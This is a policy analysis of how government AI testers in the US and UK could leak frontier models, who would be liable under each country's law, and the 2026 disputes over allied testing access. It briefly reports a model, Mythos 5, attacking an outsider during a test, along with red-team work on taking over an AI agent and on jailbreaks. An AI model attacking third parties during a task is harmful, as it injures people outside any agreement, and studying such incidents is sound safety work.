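CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which foreign intelligence services have broken into at least twice. In 2020, hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds network-management software. As many as 18,000 organizations installed the update, and the hackers explored a much smaller number of them further, including nine federal agencies. Commerce confirmed a breach at one of its bureaus, which press reports identified as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration rather than NIST. A private security company discovered the operation after it had been running for months.

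In 2023, Chinese hackers obtained a secret key that Microsoft used to sign login credentials, which let them forge credentials and read other people's email, including that of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The State Department noticed the intrusion about a month after it began, using detailed logs that Microsoft then charged extra for. The Commerce Department learned of it from Microsoft.

Neither operation could have taken anything from the American institute, because the government had not yet created it. The operations also don't show that hackers could have reached a model, because a one-terabyte file of weights is too large to email and a tester's account is usually on the developer's servers. But officials use email to arrange tests and discuss results, so an intruder who got into a mailbox might learn which model had arrived, who was testing it and what weaknesses they had found.

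Other departments involved in the wider American reviews have also been hacked. Executive Order 14409 gives the Treasury a role in developing the classified benchmarks. In December 2024, the Treasury disclosed that Chinese hackers had stolen a key from BeyondTrust, which supplied its remote technical support, and used it to get into staff computers and unclassified documents. The SolarWinds code also reached the Energy Department, whose nuclear security agency now runs OpenAI models on the Venado supercomputer. The department said it had found the code only on business networks. That is some evidence that separating networks works, though it comes from the department itself.

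AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the well-documented British breaches happened elsewhere in the public sector. Hackers got into the Electoral Commission's systems in August 2021 and stayed until staff discovered them in October 2022. The commission told the public in August 2023, and in 2024 the government blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state. In December 2025, a minister confirmed that hackers had broken into the Foreign Office that October, but did not confirm press reports that they were Chinese.

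The British cases show that a hostile state can stay in a government network undetected for fourteen months, many times longer than the 30 days that an American review of a model may last. The public may not hear about the breach until much later. These cases provide little evidence about AISI's own security, since it runs a separate research environment.

### Thefts from AI companies

AI developers have also had secrets stolen. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centers to benefit Chinese companies. He copied files to a personal account over about a year while working for Google. Hurel and colleagues use the case as an example of capability reconstruction, but they found too little public detail to tell whether the theft led to a copy of a model.

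In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff about the theft that April but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer information and seemed to be acting alone. Press reports revealed the theft in July 2024.

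Companies also lose information through their suppliers. Business Insider reported in 2025 that a contractor working on Anthropic's models had left a folder open to anyone online. The folder contained guidance on which websites workers should use when preparing training material. Hurel and colleagues cite the report and note that there was no evidence of malicious use.

Ding and the OpenAI hacker both took information about how a company builds its systems, which is harder to contain than a model's weights. Neither appears to have taken any weights.

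More thefts are publicly known at AI companies than at government testers, but this doesn't mean that the testers are better protected. The companies have many more employees, hold the weights all year round and have far more worth stealing. They also have to explain thefts to customers, investors and sometimes a court, as Google did when its engineer went on trial, while a spy caught inside a government network may never appear in court.

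## Who is responsible if a model leaks?

If a spy steals a model through a government tester, different parties may be responsible for preventing the theft, reporting it, paying for the loss and answering to the public. For example, a contractor might have lost the password, while only the developer was legally required to tell a regulator. Taxpayers might cover the loss, and an official who had never heard of the contractor might resign.

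### Who has to prevent a leak

Hurel and colleagues propose 21 sets of controls. They make the developer solely responsible for eight, and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for the other 13. The evaluator is not solely responsible for any, although only it can do some of the work, such as deciding how its staff store transcripts.

Joint responsibility works best when each side can check on the other. One proposed control requires an evaluator to undergo a security assessment before it gets access. A private testing firm will probably agree because it wants the work, and a developer can drop the firm or sue it if something goes wrong. The developer has much less power over a government. The NSA is unlikely to let a company's engineers inspect a classified network, and the company may not know who has accounts there. Each side could then assume the other was watching for intruders.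 The RUSI team's division of duties, drawn up for private evaluators, doesn't deal with this gap.

The developer keeps some preventive duties regardless of the agreement's terms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models. A company that gave its weights to a careless agency might have trouble showing that it had complied with either law.

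### What American officials may not disclose

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A closed model's weights and the details of its safeguards should easily qualify. A developer that gave them to a tester without confidentiality terms would have a weaker claim.

The U.S. *Trade Secrets Act* makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The employee loses the job and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The act covers what employees learn from their agency's own examinations as well as what companies submit, so it could apply to a tester's notes on a secret safeguard.

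The Trade Secrets Act offers little protection against carelessness. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors, the government has to prove that the employee disclosed the information and knew it was confidential. An employee who typed a password into a fake website probably doesn't meet that test. The Espionage Act does punish gross negligence, but only when the information relates to national defense. The Trade Secrets Act also doesn't cover most contractors, and the Supreme Court decided in 1979 that companies can't sue under it.

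A competitor or journalist could also request a developer's secrets under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Ropes & Gray's *Protecting Trade Secrets in FDA Submissions from FOIA Disclosure* (2025) explains that, since a 2016 change in the law, an agency withholding information must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. An agency should be able to show this easily for a model's weights.

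The FOIA exemption for business secrets became broader in 2019, when the Supreme Court stopped requiring proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Varadarajan (2024), in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, objects that the ruling helps companies hide damaging information, and welcomes two later appeals court decisions that could limit its effect. This dispute matters more for evidence that a company's safeguards are weak than for model weights, which hardly anyone thinks the government should publish.

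### Suing the American government

A developer could sue whoever stole its model, but a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to pay. The developer might then seek compensation from the government that lost the model. People can sue the federal government only where Congress has allowed it, and the rules differ for contracts, torts (wrongs such as negligence) and the taking of property.

Federal laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements. The law governing these agreements forbids the laboratory to disclose trade secrets it gets from its partner. In 2000, a company called Spectrum signed such an agreement with the Air Force to improve a conveyor for assembling bombs. It marked nearly all its drawings as proprietary and labeled its prototypes in bright orange paint.

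The Air Force then used Spectrum's work to write the requirements for a competition to supply the new conveyor. An engineer drafting them repeatedly looked at material Spectrum had produced, despite orders not to. The Air Force sent the requirements to Spectrum's competitors, and one of them won the contract. Spectrum sued in 2004 and won on liability in 2008. Judge Allegra ruled on damages in 2011, in *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Incorporated v. The United States*. The award was a little over $1.2 million, according to Law360's *Spectrum Wins $1.2M From Air Force Over Info Release*.

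A company claiming damages for a broken contract has to show that the loss was foreseeable when the two sides signed, that the breach was a substantial cause of it, and roughly how large it was. Spectrum's designs had no market price, so the judge estimated what a willing buyer would have paid for them. According to Seyfarth's *Court of Federal Claims Details How to Compute Damages for Misappropriation*, the judge multiplied the number of conveyors the Air Force expected to buy by Spectrum's price and a reasonable profit margin, then reduced the result to reflect the risk that the profits would never be earned.

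This method would be hard to apply to a stolen AI model. Spectrum lost the business that its secret was supposed to bring in, but if a foreign state quietly copied a developer's model, the developer would still have the model and its customers. The developer might be able to prove only a small loss, even if the state used the copy to break into hospitals and power companies.

CAISI's agreements may not offer the same protection as Spectrum's. If the 2024 memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson reported, a developer couldn't win damages just by showing that CAISI had broken one. The newer agreements might be binding, or might fall under the law on cooperative research, but their terms are not public.

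Without a contract, a developer could try suing under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which covers wrongs that federal employees commit at work. In August 2000, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put a small drug company's manufacturing secrets on its website. The secrets stayed up for five months, including several weeks after the company first complained. The company sued for more than $1.3 billion.

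The federal government is immune from tort claims over decisions that involve judgment about public policy. *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2005) let a drug company's claims against the FDA for publishing its trade secrets go ahead, because federal law prohibited the disclosure and so left the agency no choice to make. The ruling did not decide whether the FDA owed the company anything.

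A hack would be a harder case. Officials have to weigh cost, speed and risk when they decide how to protect a network, and a court would probably treat many of those decisions as policy. A developer would have a better chance of winning if an employee had broken a specific security rule.

A company that has a contract with the government may not be able to sue in tort instead. In a dispute over boat designs that the Navy had passed to outside contractors, a trial court awarded damages for the misuse of trade secrets. The Fifth Circuit (2012) accepted that the Federal Tort Claims Act covers such misuse, but threw out the award because the claim depended on a contract and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. The Federal Circuit agreed in *U.S. Marine, Inc. v. United States* (2013). A developer with a binding agreement would probably end up in the same court, where its rights would depend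 on the terms it had negotiated.

The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that such property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, and it had a claim only over the data it submitted when the law gave it good reason to expect secrecy.

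The Congressional Research Service's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States* (2026) explains that a taking must be an authorized government act. That would rule out most claims over a hacker's theft or an employee's unauthorized leak. A claim would be stronger if officials deliberately gave a model's secrets to another company. Even then, the government could argue that the developer had voluntarily exchanged its secrets for a benefit, and such an exchange generally defeats a claim.

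In *Vanda*, a drug company accused the FDA of passing its secrets to makers of generic drugs. A court ruled in January 2025 that some of the information had come from the FDA itself and so was not the company's property. The company had already published the rest in a patent application. If the ruling survives the company's appeal, a developer might also struggle to claim ownership of a weakness that CAISI discovered.

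### What victims of the personnel office breach recovered

The largest test of who pays when hackers steal data from an American agency involved the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles personnel records and background checks for federal workers. In 2014, hackers used a contractor's stolen credentials to get into OPM's network and took about 21.5 million background-check records. FedScoop's *Office of Personnel Management hack $63M settlement approved by federal judge* reports that the intrusions were thought to involve two groups sponsored by the Chinese government.

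The inspector general of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had been reporting serious security problems since 2007, and in 2014 advised the agency to shut down systems that lacked valid security authorizations. OPM kept them running. The D.C. Circuit's *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation* (2019) let victims of the breach pursue a claim that the agency had knowingly failed to protect them. It also held that OPM's contractor did not share the government's immunity, because the contractor had not shown that the government directed the alleged security failures.

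The two sides settled in 2022 for $63 million. Orrick (2022) reported that the government would pay $60 million and the contractor $3 million. Victims had to prove that they had lost money or paid working time. More than 27,000 people filed claims, but only a little over 5,000 received anything. They shared $4.8 million, or about $960 each. The remaining $58.2 million was due to go back to the Treasury, according to Government Executive's *Feds claims just 7% of available funds from OPM breach settlement* (2025). The victims' lawyers got $7 million under the agreement.

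The OPM victims sued under the Privacy Act, which protects records about individuals, so a developer could not use it to sue over a stolen model. A developer might still do better in court than most of those victims did, because it would have lawyers and good records of its costs. But the OPM case took about ten years from theft to final payment, and a stolen model would be long out of date by then.

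The public response was faster. OPM's director resigned after the breaches became known, as FEDweek's *Settlement Over OPM Database Breaches Approved* notes, and Congress provided victims with free credit monitoring. The agency's two contracts for that service were together worth up to $756 million, far more than the settlement. Federal agencies must also tell Congress about a major security incident within seven days. Congress could therefore learn quickly of a theft from CAISI, but the rule doesn't require the agency to tell the developer.

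### The law in Britain

A developer that shared a secret with AISI could sue for breach of confidence if AISI misused it. Under a test that English judges have used since a 1968 case about a moped engine, the developer would have to show that the information was confidential, that AISI had a duty to keep it confidential, and that AISI used or disclosed it without permission. The developer could easily show the first two if AISI had accepted a model in confidence.

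If hackers steal a model from AISI, the developer's claim against AISI for breach of confidence may fail. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), a customer sued an electronics retailer after hackers got into its systems. The High Court rejected the confidence claim because the retailer had not done anything with the customer's information. Breach of confidence forbids people to misuse secrets but doesn't require them to maintain good security. A developer that wants AISI to have that duty should therefore put it in a contract.

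The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the British government over contracts and torts much as they would sue a private company. It has no direct equivalent of the American immunity for policy decisions, although British judges are cautious about second-guessing such decisions. A court can't use an ordinary injunction to order a department to delete its copy of a model, but it can declare that the developer is entitled to have the copy deleted.

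The government might not have to pay for what a rogue employee did. In 2020, the Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who put his colleagues' payroll data online to settle a grudge. An AISI researcher who sold a model to a foreign state would also be acting for private reasons.

That researcher could go to prison under section 2 of the National Security Act 2023, which makes it a crime to obtain or disclose a trade secret without permission for a foreign power, or with the intention of benefiting one. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The American Trade Secrets Act has a maximum of one year, but American prosecutors can seek up to 15 years under a separate law on economic espionage. The British offense covers hackers as well as insiders. If hackers act entirely abroad, it applies only when a British person or organization has the secret.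 This could matter if they use a tester's stolen key to reach a server in California.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 protects particular kinds of information, such as defense and intelligence secrets, and some information that would help people commit crimes. It does not automatically cover a company's model. Where the act applies, officials and contractors can face up to three months in prison for failing to take reasonable care of a document, and up to two years for a damaging disclosure.

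Britain's Freedom of Information Act has several exemptions that could protect a model. Officials can withhold information that someone else gave them in confidence, if releasing it would give that person a good legal claim. They can also withhold trade secrets, commercially sensitive information and material that affects national security, but they must normally weigh the public interest in disclosing these first. The exemptions don't help after a theft, when ministers would have to answer to Parliament. It can question them and call officials to give evidence, though ministers could refuse to discuss the details in public.

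### When the developer has to tell someone

Laws on reporting AI incidents mostly apply to developers, wherever the theft happened. They differ in whether a theft counts if nobody gets hurt.

| Rules | Deadline for a report | Would a theft of weights count if it caused no known injury? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not |
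| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably |

California's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorized access to a model's weights, but only if it results in death or injury. A hostile state could therefore steal a developer's best model without the developer having to report it under that part of the law. New York's legislature first passed a broader definition, which covered thefts that increased the risk of severe harm, and later brought the law closer to California's. Both states' laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a very capable model trained with less computation might be exempt.

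The European code lists copying a model's weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, and the duty to report is clearest for a model already on the European market. A company that hasn't signed the code still has to report serious incidents under the AI Act, which defines them mainly by harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment.

None of these deadlines helps much if the developer doesn't know about the theft. The European deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the breach, and California's from when it discovers the incident. In AISI's July 2026 incident, OpenAI heard from the institute six days after the alert. If a tester took that long to report stolen weights, it would take longer than the European code allows the developer.

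### Four ways a leak could happen

Suppose a hacker steals a tester's access key and uses a helpful-only model for three weeks. An American tester who lost the key by accident has probably committed no crime. The developer might have a tort claim if the tester broke a specific rule about storing keys, but probably not if the agency had chosen a weak rule. In Britain, the *Warren* decision would make a claim for breach of confidence difficult, and the developer would have to rely on a contract or try to prove negligence. The contract would ideally set a deadline for reporting a lost key and specify who pays for its misuse. The deadline could matter a great deal, since misuse of the key stolen from METR cost nearly $29,000 a day.

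If hackers copied the weights from a government computer, the developer could lose far more but would face many of the same legal obstacles. A court would probably not treat the theft as a taking, and American officials could defend many of their security choices as policy judgments. The developer would have the best claim if the government had broken a binding promise to meet a particular standard, such as one of RAND's security levels. The public doesn't know whether any agreement contains such a promise. If an employee sold the weights, prosecutors in both countries would have strong laws to use, but the developer might still get nothing from the government.

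It may be unclear who owned a leaked list of weaknesses. If the developer wrote the list, the developer has a good claim to secrecy in both the United States and Britain. If CAISI found the weaknesses itself, the *Vanda* ruling weakens any claim that the list was the developer's property. The fourth exemption in America's freedom of information law and Britain's exemption for confidential information also cover only information that the government obtained from someone else. Officials in both countries might therefore have to use exemptions for national security or law enforcement instead.

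Courts could also force the release of such a list. In a June 2026 alert on Executive Order 14409, Ropes & Gray warned that lawyers might later subpoena data that companies had shared with the order's new clearinghouse for software flaws. A subpoena for a tester's files on a model would create a similar problem. An agreement could require the tester to warn the developer before handing anything over, and could also state who owns the findings.

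The last case is a model that attacks an outsider during a test, as Mythos 5 did at AISI. The victim has no agreement with the tester or the developer, and may not know that a test was happening. An American victim could sue the US government over a careless mistake in setting up the test, but the government would probably claim immunity for a deliberate decision to allow internet access. Someone hurt in another country could not use the American tort act. In Britain, the victim could sue the government for negligence but would have to show that it owed strangers on the internet a duty of care, which would be easier for physical damage than for lost time or money.

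A private contractor running the test would have less protection. The OPM ruling suggests the contractor would share the government's immunity only if the government had directed the mistake. The victim might also sue the developer for supplying an unsafe model, and the developer would answer that the tester had asked for the safeguards to be off. Criminal charges are less likely, because computer-crime laws in both countries generally require intent or knowledge. A contract between the developer and the tester could decide which of them covers the victim's losses, but it couldn't take away the victim's right to sue either one.

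### Who should bear the loss

The case for leaving the loss with the developer is that it knows the model best and decides what to share. It can cap the use of a key, refuse to hand over the weights and buy insurance. It also benefits because it can tell customers that a government has tested its model. Hurel and colleagues include liability waivers for good-faith research among their suggested controls, which would protect small evaluators that could never afford to replace a frontier model. But a government doesn't need that protection, and if the developer always pays, officials have less reason to spend money on security. Developers would also have a good reason to share less, which they can do because sharing is voluntary.

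Making the government pay would be fairer in one respect, because the public gets much of the benefit from testing. It could also reassure companies that can't inspect a classified network. But a careless agency could keep its whole budget, because a central Treasury fund usually pays court judgments against the United States. American agencies also generally can't promise to cover unlimited losses, since they aren't allowed to commit money that Congress hasn't approved. A developer would have to accept a cap or ask Congress for special authority.

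The third approach puts the loss on whoever controlled the system the thief broke into. This is the best starting point, because that organization had the most power to prevent the theft. A government would be responsible for weights on its own computers, and a developer for weights on its own servers. This approach would also make officials think carefully before asking for a copy.

A stolen key is harder to deal with because the thief takes it from one organization and uses it on another's computers. Banks and their customers have a similar problem with stolen credit cards. Under US law, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized charges, and nothing for charges made after reporting the card missing. A testing agreement could make the tester pay for losses that occur before it reports the theft, up to a cap, and make the developer pay for later losses, since only the developer can shut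 off the key. The developer could also pay for any loss above a spending limit it had promised to set.

Applying any of these rules would require evidence of where the thief got in. A government that lost a model from a classified network would hold most of that evidence and might refuse to release it. The agreement could let an investigator with a security clearance examine the logs and tell both sides only who was at fault. Otherwise, the developer might be owed compensation but be unable to prove its claim.

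## Does testing by allied governments add to the risk?

When CAISI and AISI both test a model, a thief has two institutes to attack. Each has its own staff, accounts, computers and records of what it found. Developers accepted this extra exposure for about two years. In 2026 the US government began to restrict foreign access to American models, and for several weeks that fall AISI could not count on early access.

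### How the two institutes worked together

After the two governments agreed in April 2024 to coordinate their testing, the institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October. More joint work followed in 2025. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that this work was meant to teach governments about AI's risks and help developers secure their systems. Anthropic let both institutes attack the same safeguards. The institutes divided the work more in OpenAI's project, with CAISI looking for ways to take over ChatGPT Agent while AISI worked on defenses against biological misuse.

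AISI seems to have brought more people and money than CAISI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said AISI has more overall capacity, according to The Next Web. In April 2026, AISI published a test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated network attack and succeeded in three of ten attempts. CAISI's main advantages are that it is part of the government that oversees the companies and has links to American agencies with secret knowledge of weapons and hacking.

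Sharing findings saves effort, but it also gives hackers more places to steal them from. If AISI discovers a jailbreak and sends it to CAISI, both governments hold a copy. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and Chinese hackers were reading the Commerce Secretary's email in 2023.

### The export controls of June 2026

On June 9, Anthropic launched two versions of one model. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 had safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had some of them lifted for a small group of organizations that defend computer systems and run infrastructure.

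Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States. The order followed a disagreement over a possible jailbreak and, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes, covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no way to limit Fable 5 to American citizens, so it shut both models off for everyone.

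On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of approved defenders and infrastructure providers, but did not mention any change for Fable 5 in its letter, according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so it had regained access within weeks.

HSF Kramer describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Nationality is a crude way to decide who gets a model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from international partners. Its literal wording also excluded a vetted British official while leaving any American customer eligible. A foreign spy using a stolen American account would have passed a citizenship check.

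American testing did not prevent the emergency either. Anthropic gave the US government a preview of the model before release and the two worked together to reduce the risks, but within days of the launch they disagreed about whether the safeguards were good enough. This is some reason to want a second government's opinion, although nobody knows whether AISI would have settled the dispute.

### The models that AISI did not get

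The US government's influence over access grew during the summer. In July, ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that officials were choosing which organizations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approved companies' releases. The August framework was unpublished, so outsiders were unsure whether a foreign government could be an approved partner.

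Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organizations had received it, and called it the first major model a developer had kept from AISI before launch. Anthropic did not explain the decision, but its announcement said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after long talks, but it did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

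The British government avoided criticizing Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with the company and that "these risks do not stop at national borders," according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The spokesperson also said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

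On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

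Kelly connected the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on September 22. Anyone could use those models by the time the public heard about the request. AISI stood to lose the chance to test them earlier, and perhaps access to the versions with fewer safeguards.

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn the request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The change covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the White House and the two companies Reuters approached did not immediately comment.

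At least one later model did reach AISI. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and the system card, the developer's report on its safety tests, has a section on testing by AISI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the card two days after the launch, so AISI almost certainly had the model before the public did. The section is in the part of the card on alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so it is weaker evidence that AISI could test the model's hacking abilities with the safeguards off.

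It is less clear what happened with other companies' models in October and November. Any released in the first days of October may have been covered by the request. Britain does not publish a list of the models it is testing. AISI's December warning about AI agents drew on pre-deployment tests, but that does not show that AISI saw every leading model that fall.

### The security case for fewer testers

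Every access key, stored answer and note on a model's weaknesses at AISI adds to the exposure that CAISI's testing has already created. Testing in Britain also involves a second legal system. A developer that lost a model through AISI might have to sue in Britain, where the *Warren* decision makes it hard to win a breach-of-confidence claim over a hack. It would also have to rely on British officials to tell it about the theft. Trump's AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but an American task force has no authority over a British institute. The argument is weaker for criminal penalties, because Britain's maximum sentence for passing trade secrets to a foreign power is close to the American one.

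American officials would also have to rely on British background checks. They cannot interview AISI's staff whenever they like or monitor its network, and an investigator tracing a leak would need help from both governments. But the two countries have exchanged intercepted communications under a formal agreement since 1946, so they already have arrangements for sharing secrets with each other's cleared staff. The US government could ask AISI to use those arrangements for its most sensitive tests.

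For some models, AISI adds little to the number of outside organizations with early access. HSF Kramer says a few dozen organizations had early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for cyber defenders. Each had at least one account through which a thief could reach the model. AISI's access may be more dangerous than a typical partner's, because AISI can ask for helpful-only versions. But a developer worried about the total number of accounts would reduce the risk more by reviewing the partners' security than by removing AISI.

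According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, a spy could steal the weights from the companies and would not need to target AISI, which is not known to have them. The spy would still have to target AISI to get its test results.

### What the United States would lose

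If AISI were left out, American officials would lose some of the expertise they use to judge American companies' models. CAISI could hire more people, but finding specialists and building practice networks as demanding as AISI's would take time, and CAISI's leadership problems in 2026 would probably have made that harder.

A second institute also checks the first one's findings. If each had a 30 percent chance of missing a particular flaw, and their mistakes were independent, there would be only a 9 percent chance that both missed it. The real benefit is probably smaller, because institutes that share methods tend to overlook the same things. The benefit would be larger if each institute designed its tests separately and compared results only afterward, which would also leave fewer shared files to steal.

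Allies would lose warning time if they relied on American tests. A government that learns in advance that a model can break into hospital networks can tell hospitals to prepare. Without its own test, it depends on what Washington chooses to share. If the United States tested first and the manufacturer fixed a flaw as a result, foreign users of the same software would still benefit. But hackers often study a published fix to find the flaw it corrects, so a British hospital that was slow to install the fix could be in more danger than before.

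In the longer term, according to the RUSI commentary, allies that can lose access overnight have a reason to build their own models or rely on models with public weights, many of them Chinese. That would reduce the number of foreigners with early access to American models, but also American influence over how those countries use AI.

### Was it protectionism?

British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organization founded by the former prime minister, expected more protectionism. He argued that the US government regards the country's lead in AI as a security asset and could see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

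The administration's statements partly support this. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to test the models first "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Trump had also said that "globalist" organizations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

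The same official also gave a security reason, which was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. That is a reason for the United States to go first, but it doesn't concern whether AISI can keep a model safe, even though American officials could easily have cited AISI's July incident. Based on what officials have said, fear of theft through Britain therefore looks unlikely to have been the main motive.

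Some people suspect the motive was retaliation. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* notes that the June controls followed a public fight between Anthropic and the administration over military use of Claude, which raised concern that officials could use model reviews and export controls to punish companies that defy them. Retaliation might explain the treatment of Anthropic in June, but not a September request that also covered OpenAI.

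Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 is also uncertain. Butcher and Kommersant say Anthropic was responding to a White House request, but the company released the model more than three weeks before Politico reported that request. Officials may have asked privately much earlier, which would fit the claim of a standing policy. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra at about the same time fits that claim only if American agencies had already finished with the model. Anthropic may also have been cautious without being asked, because it had to shut down two models in June.

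### Testing in turn or not at all

The September request, as officials described it, would have put American testing first without permanently excluding AISI. The difference matters for security because delaying AISI's access doesn't reduce the total amount of access, while excluding it does. Suppose an American review takes 30 days and a British one takes 20, and count one institute's access for one day as a tester-day. Testing in sequence would total 50 tester-days, and excluding AISI would reduce that to 30.

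| Arrangement | Days with testers before release | Tester-days before release |
|---|---|---|
| Both institutes test at once | 30 | 50 |
| CAISI tests first, then AISI, then release | 50 | 50 |
| CAISI tests before release, AISI after it | 30 | 30 |
| Only CAISI tests | 30 | 30 |

Having CAISI and AISI test a model one after the other before release doesn't reduce the total access a thief could exploit, and it keeps the unreleased model with testers for 20 more days. If the developer delays the release to make room for AISI, a thief who steals the model early also gets a longer head start. But the developer can fix flaws CAISI finds before AISI also records them, and has only one institute to investigate if something leaks during the first month.

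A developer in a hurry is more likely to release on schedule and let AISI start testing afterward. An ordinary testing account is then worth little to a thief, because the public can buy the same access. But a helpful-only account is still valuable, and AISI's warnings would come after criminals had started using the model.

Waiting for release wouldn't let AISI test Mythos, because the public never gets that version. AISI could open an ordinary account and test Fable, which is the same underlying model, but its safeguards would hide much of what Mythos can do. Unless Anthropic agreed to give AISI more access, waiting would effectively exclude it from the tests that matter most for hacking.

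The US government could protect its first look without causing that delay. In a 30-day review, CAISI could test the model alone for the first ten days, and AISI could join it for the remaining 20. Testers would then have the model for no longer than in a review by the US alone.

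## Do testing partnerships make theft by a hostile state easier or harder?

A testing partnership gives a hostile state a second target for stealing an unreleased model, but it may also help the developer protect its own copy. Which effect is larger depends on what the tester holds, how well each organization guards it, and whether the developer's security improves. Reliable figures on these factors aren't public, so people on both sides of the debate argue mostly from general principles and a few reported cases.

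### The case that partnerships make theft easier

A state that wants to steal a model can attack whichever organization guards it worst. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that as the Energy Department's laboratories harden their systems, attackers have more reason to target weaker points in the laboratories' partnerships with AI companies, and that every new partner or cloud connection gives them another point to attack. The commentary notes that Silk Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, has already used stolen API keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. A government tester's key to an unreleased model would be an obvious target for the same method.

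Hurel and colleagues at RUSI warn that an intruder can use minor access to gain more. The intruder might start with an account that can only send prompts, use it to learn how the system works, and then look for a way to get more privileges. Test results can help the intruder because they describe known weaknesses and defenses. A tester's threat model, which sets out who might attack a system and how, could also help the intruder choose targets.

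CAISI may hold material like this on several competing companies. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that five developers give the center early access. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work with several companies could accidentally tell one company what they know about another's systems. A spy who recruited such an evaluator could learn about all of those companies.

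Concentrating testing in one agency doesn't necessarily expose more models on average. Suppose five developers each used a different tester, and each tester had a 2 percent chance of a serious break-in in a year. The chance of at least one break-in would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent, but usually only one company would be exposed. If all five used the same agency, the chance would be 2 percent, but a break-in could expose all five. The average number of companies exposed would then be 0.1 a year in both cases.

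A hostile state would still prefer to target the single agency, because one operation could yield five companies' secrets. It would therefore put more effort into that operation, and the agency's risk of theft would probably rise above 2 percent. The agency could respond by spending more on security than five small testers could afford. Whether holding the secrets in one place helps the thief depends on whether the agency spends that money.

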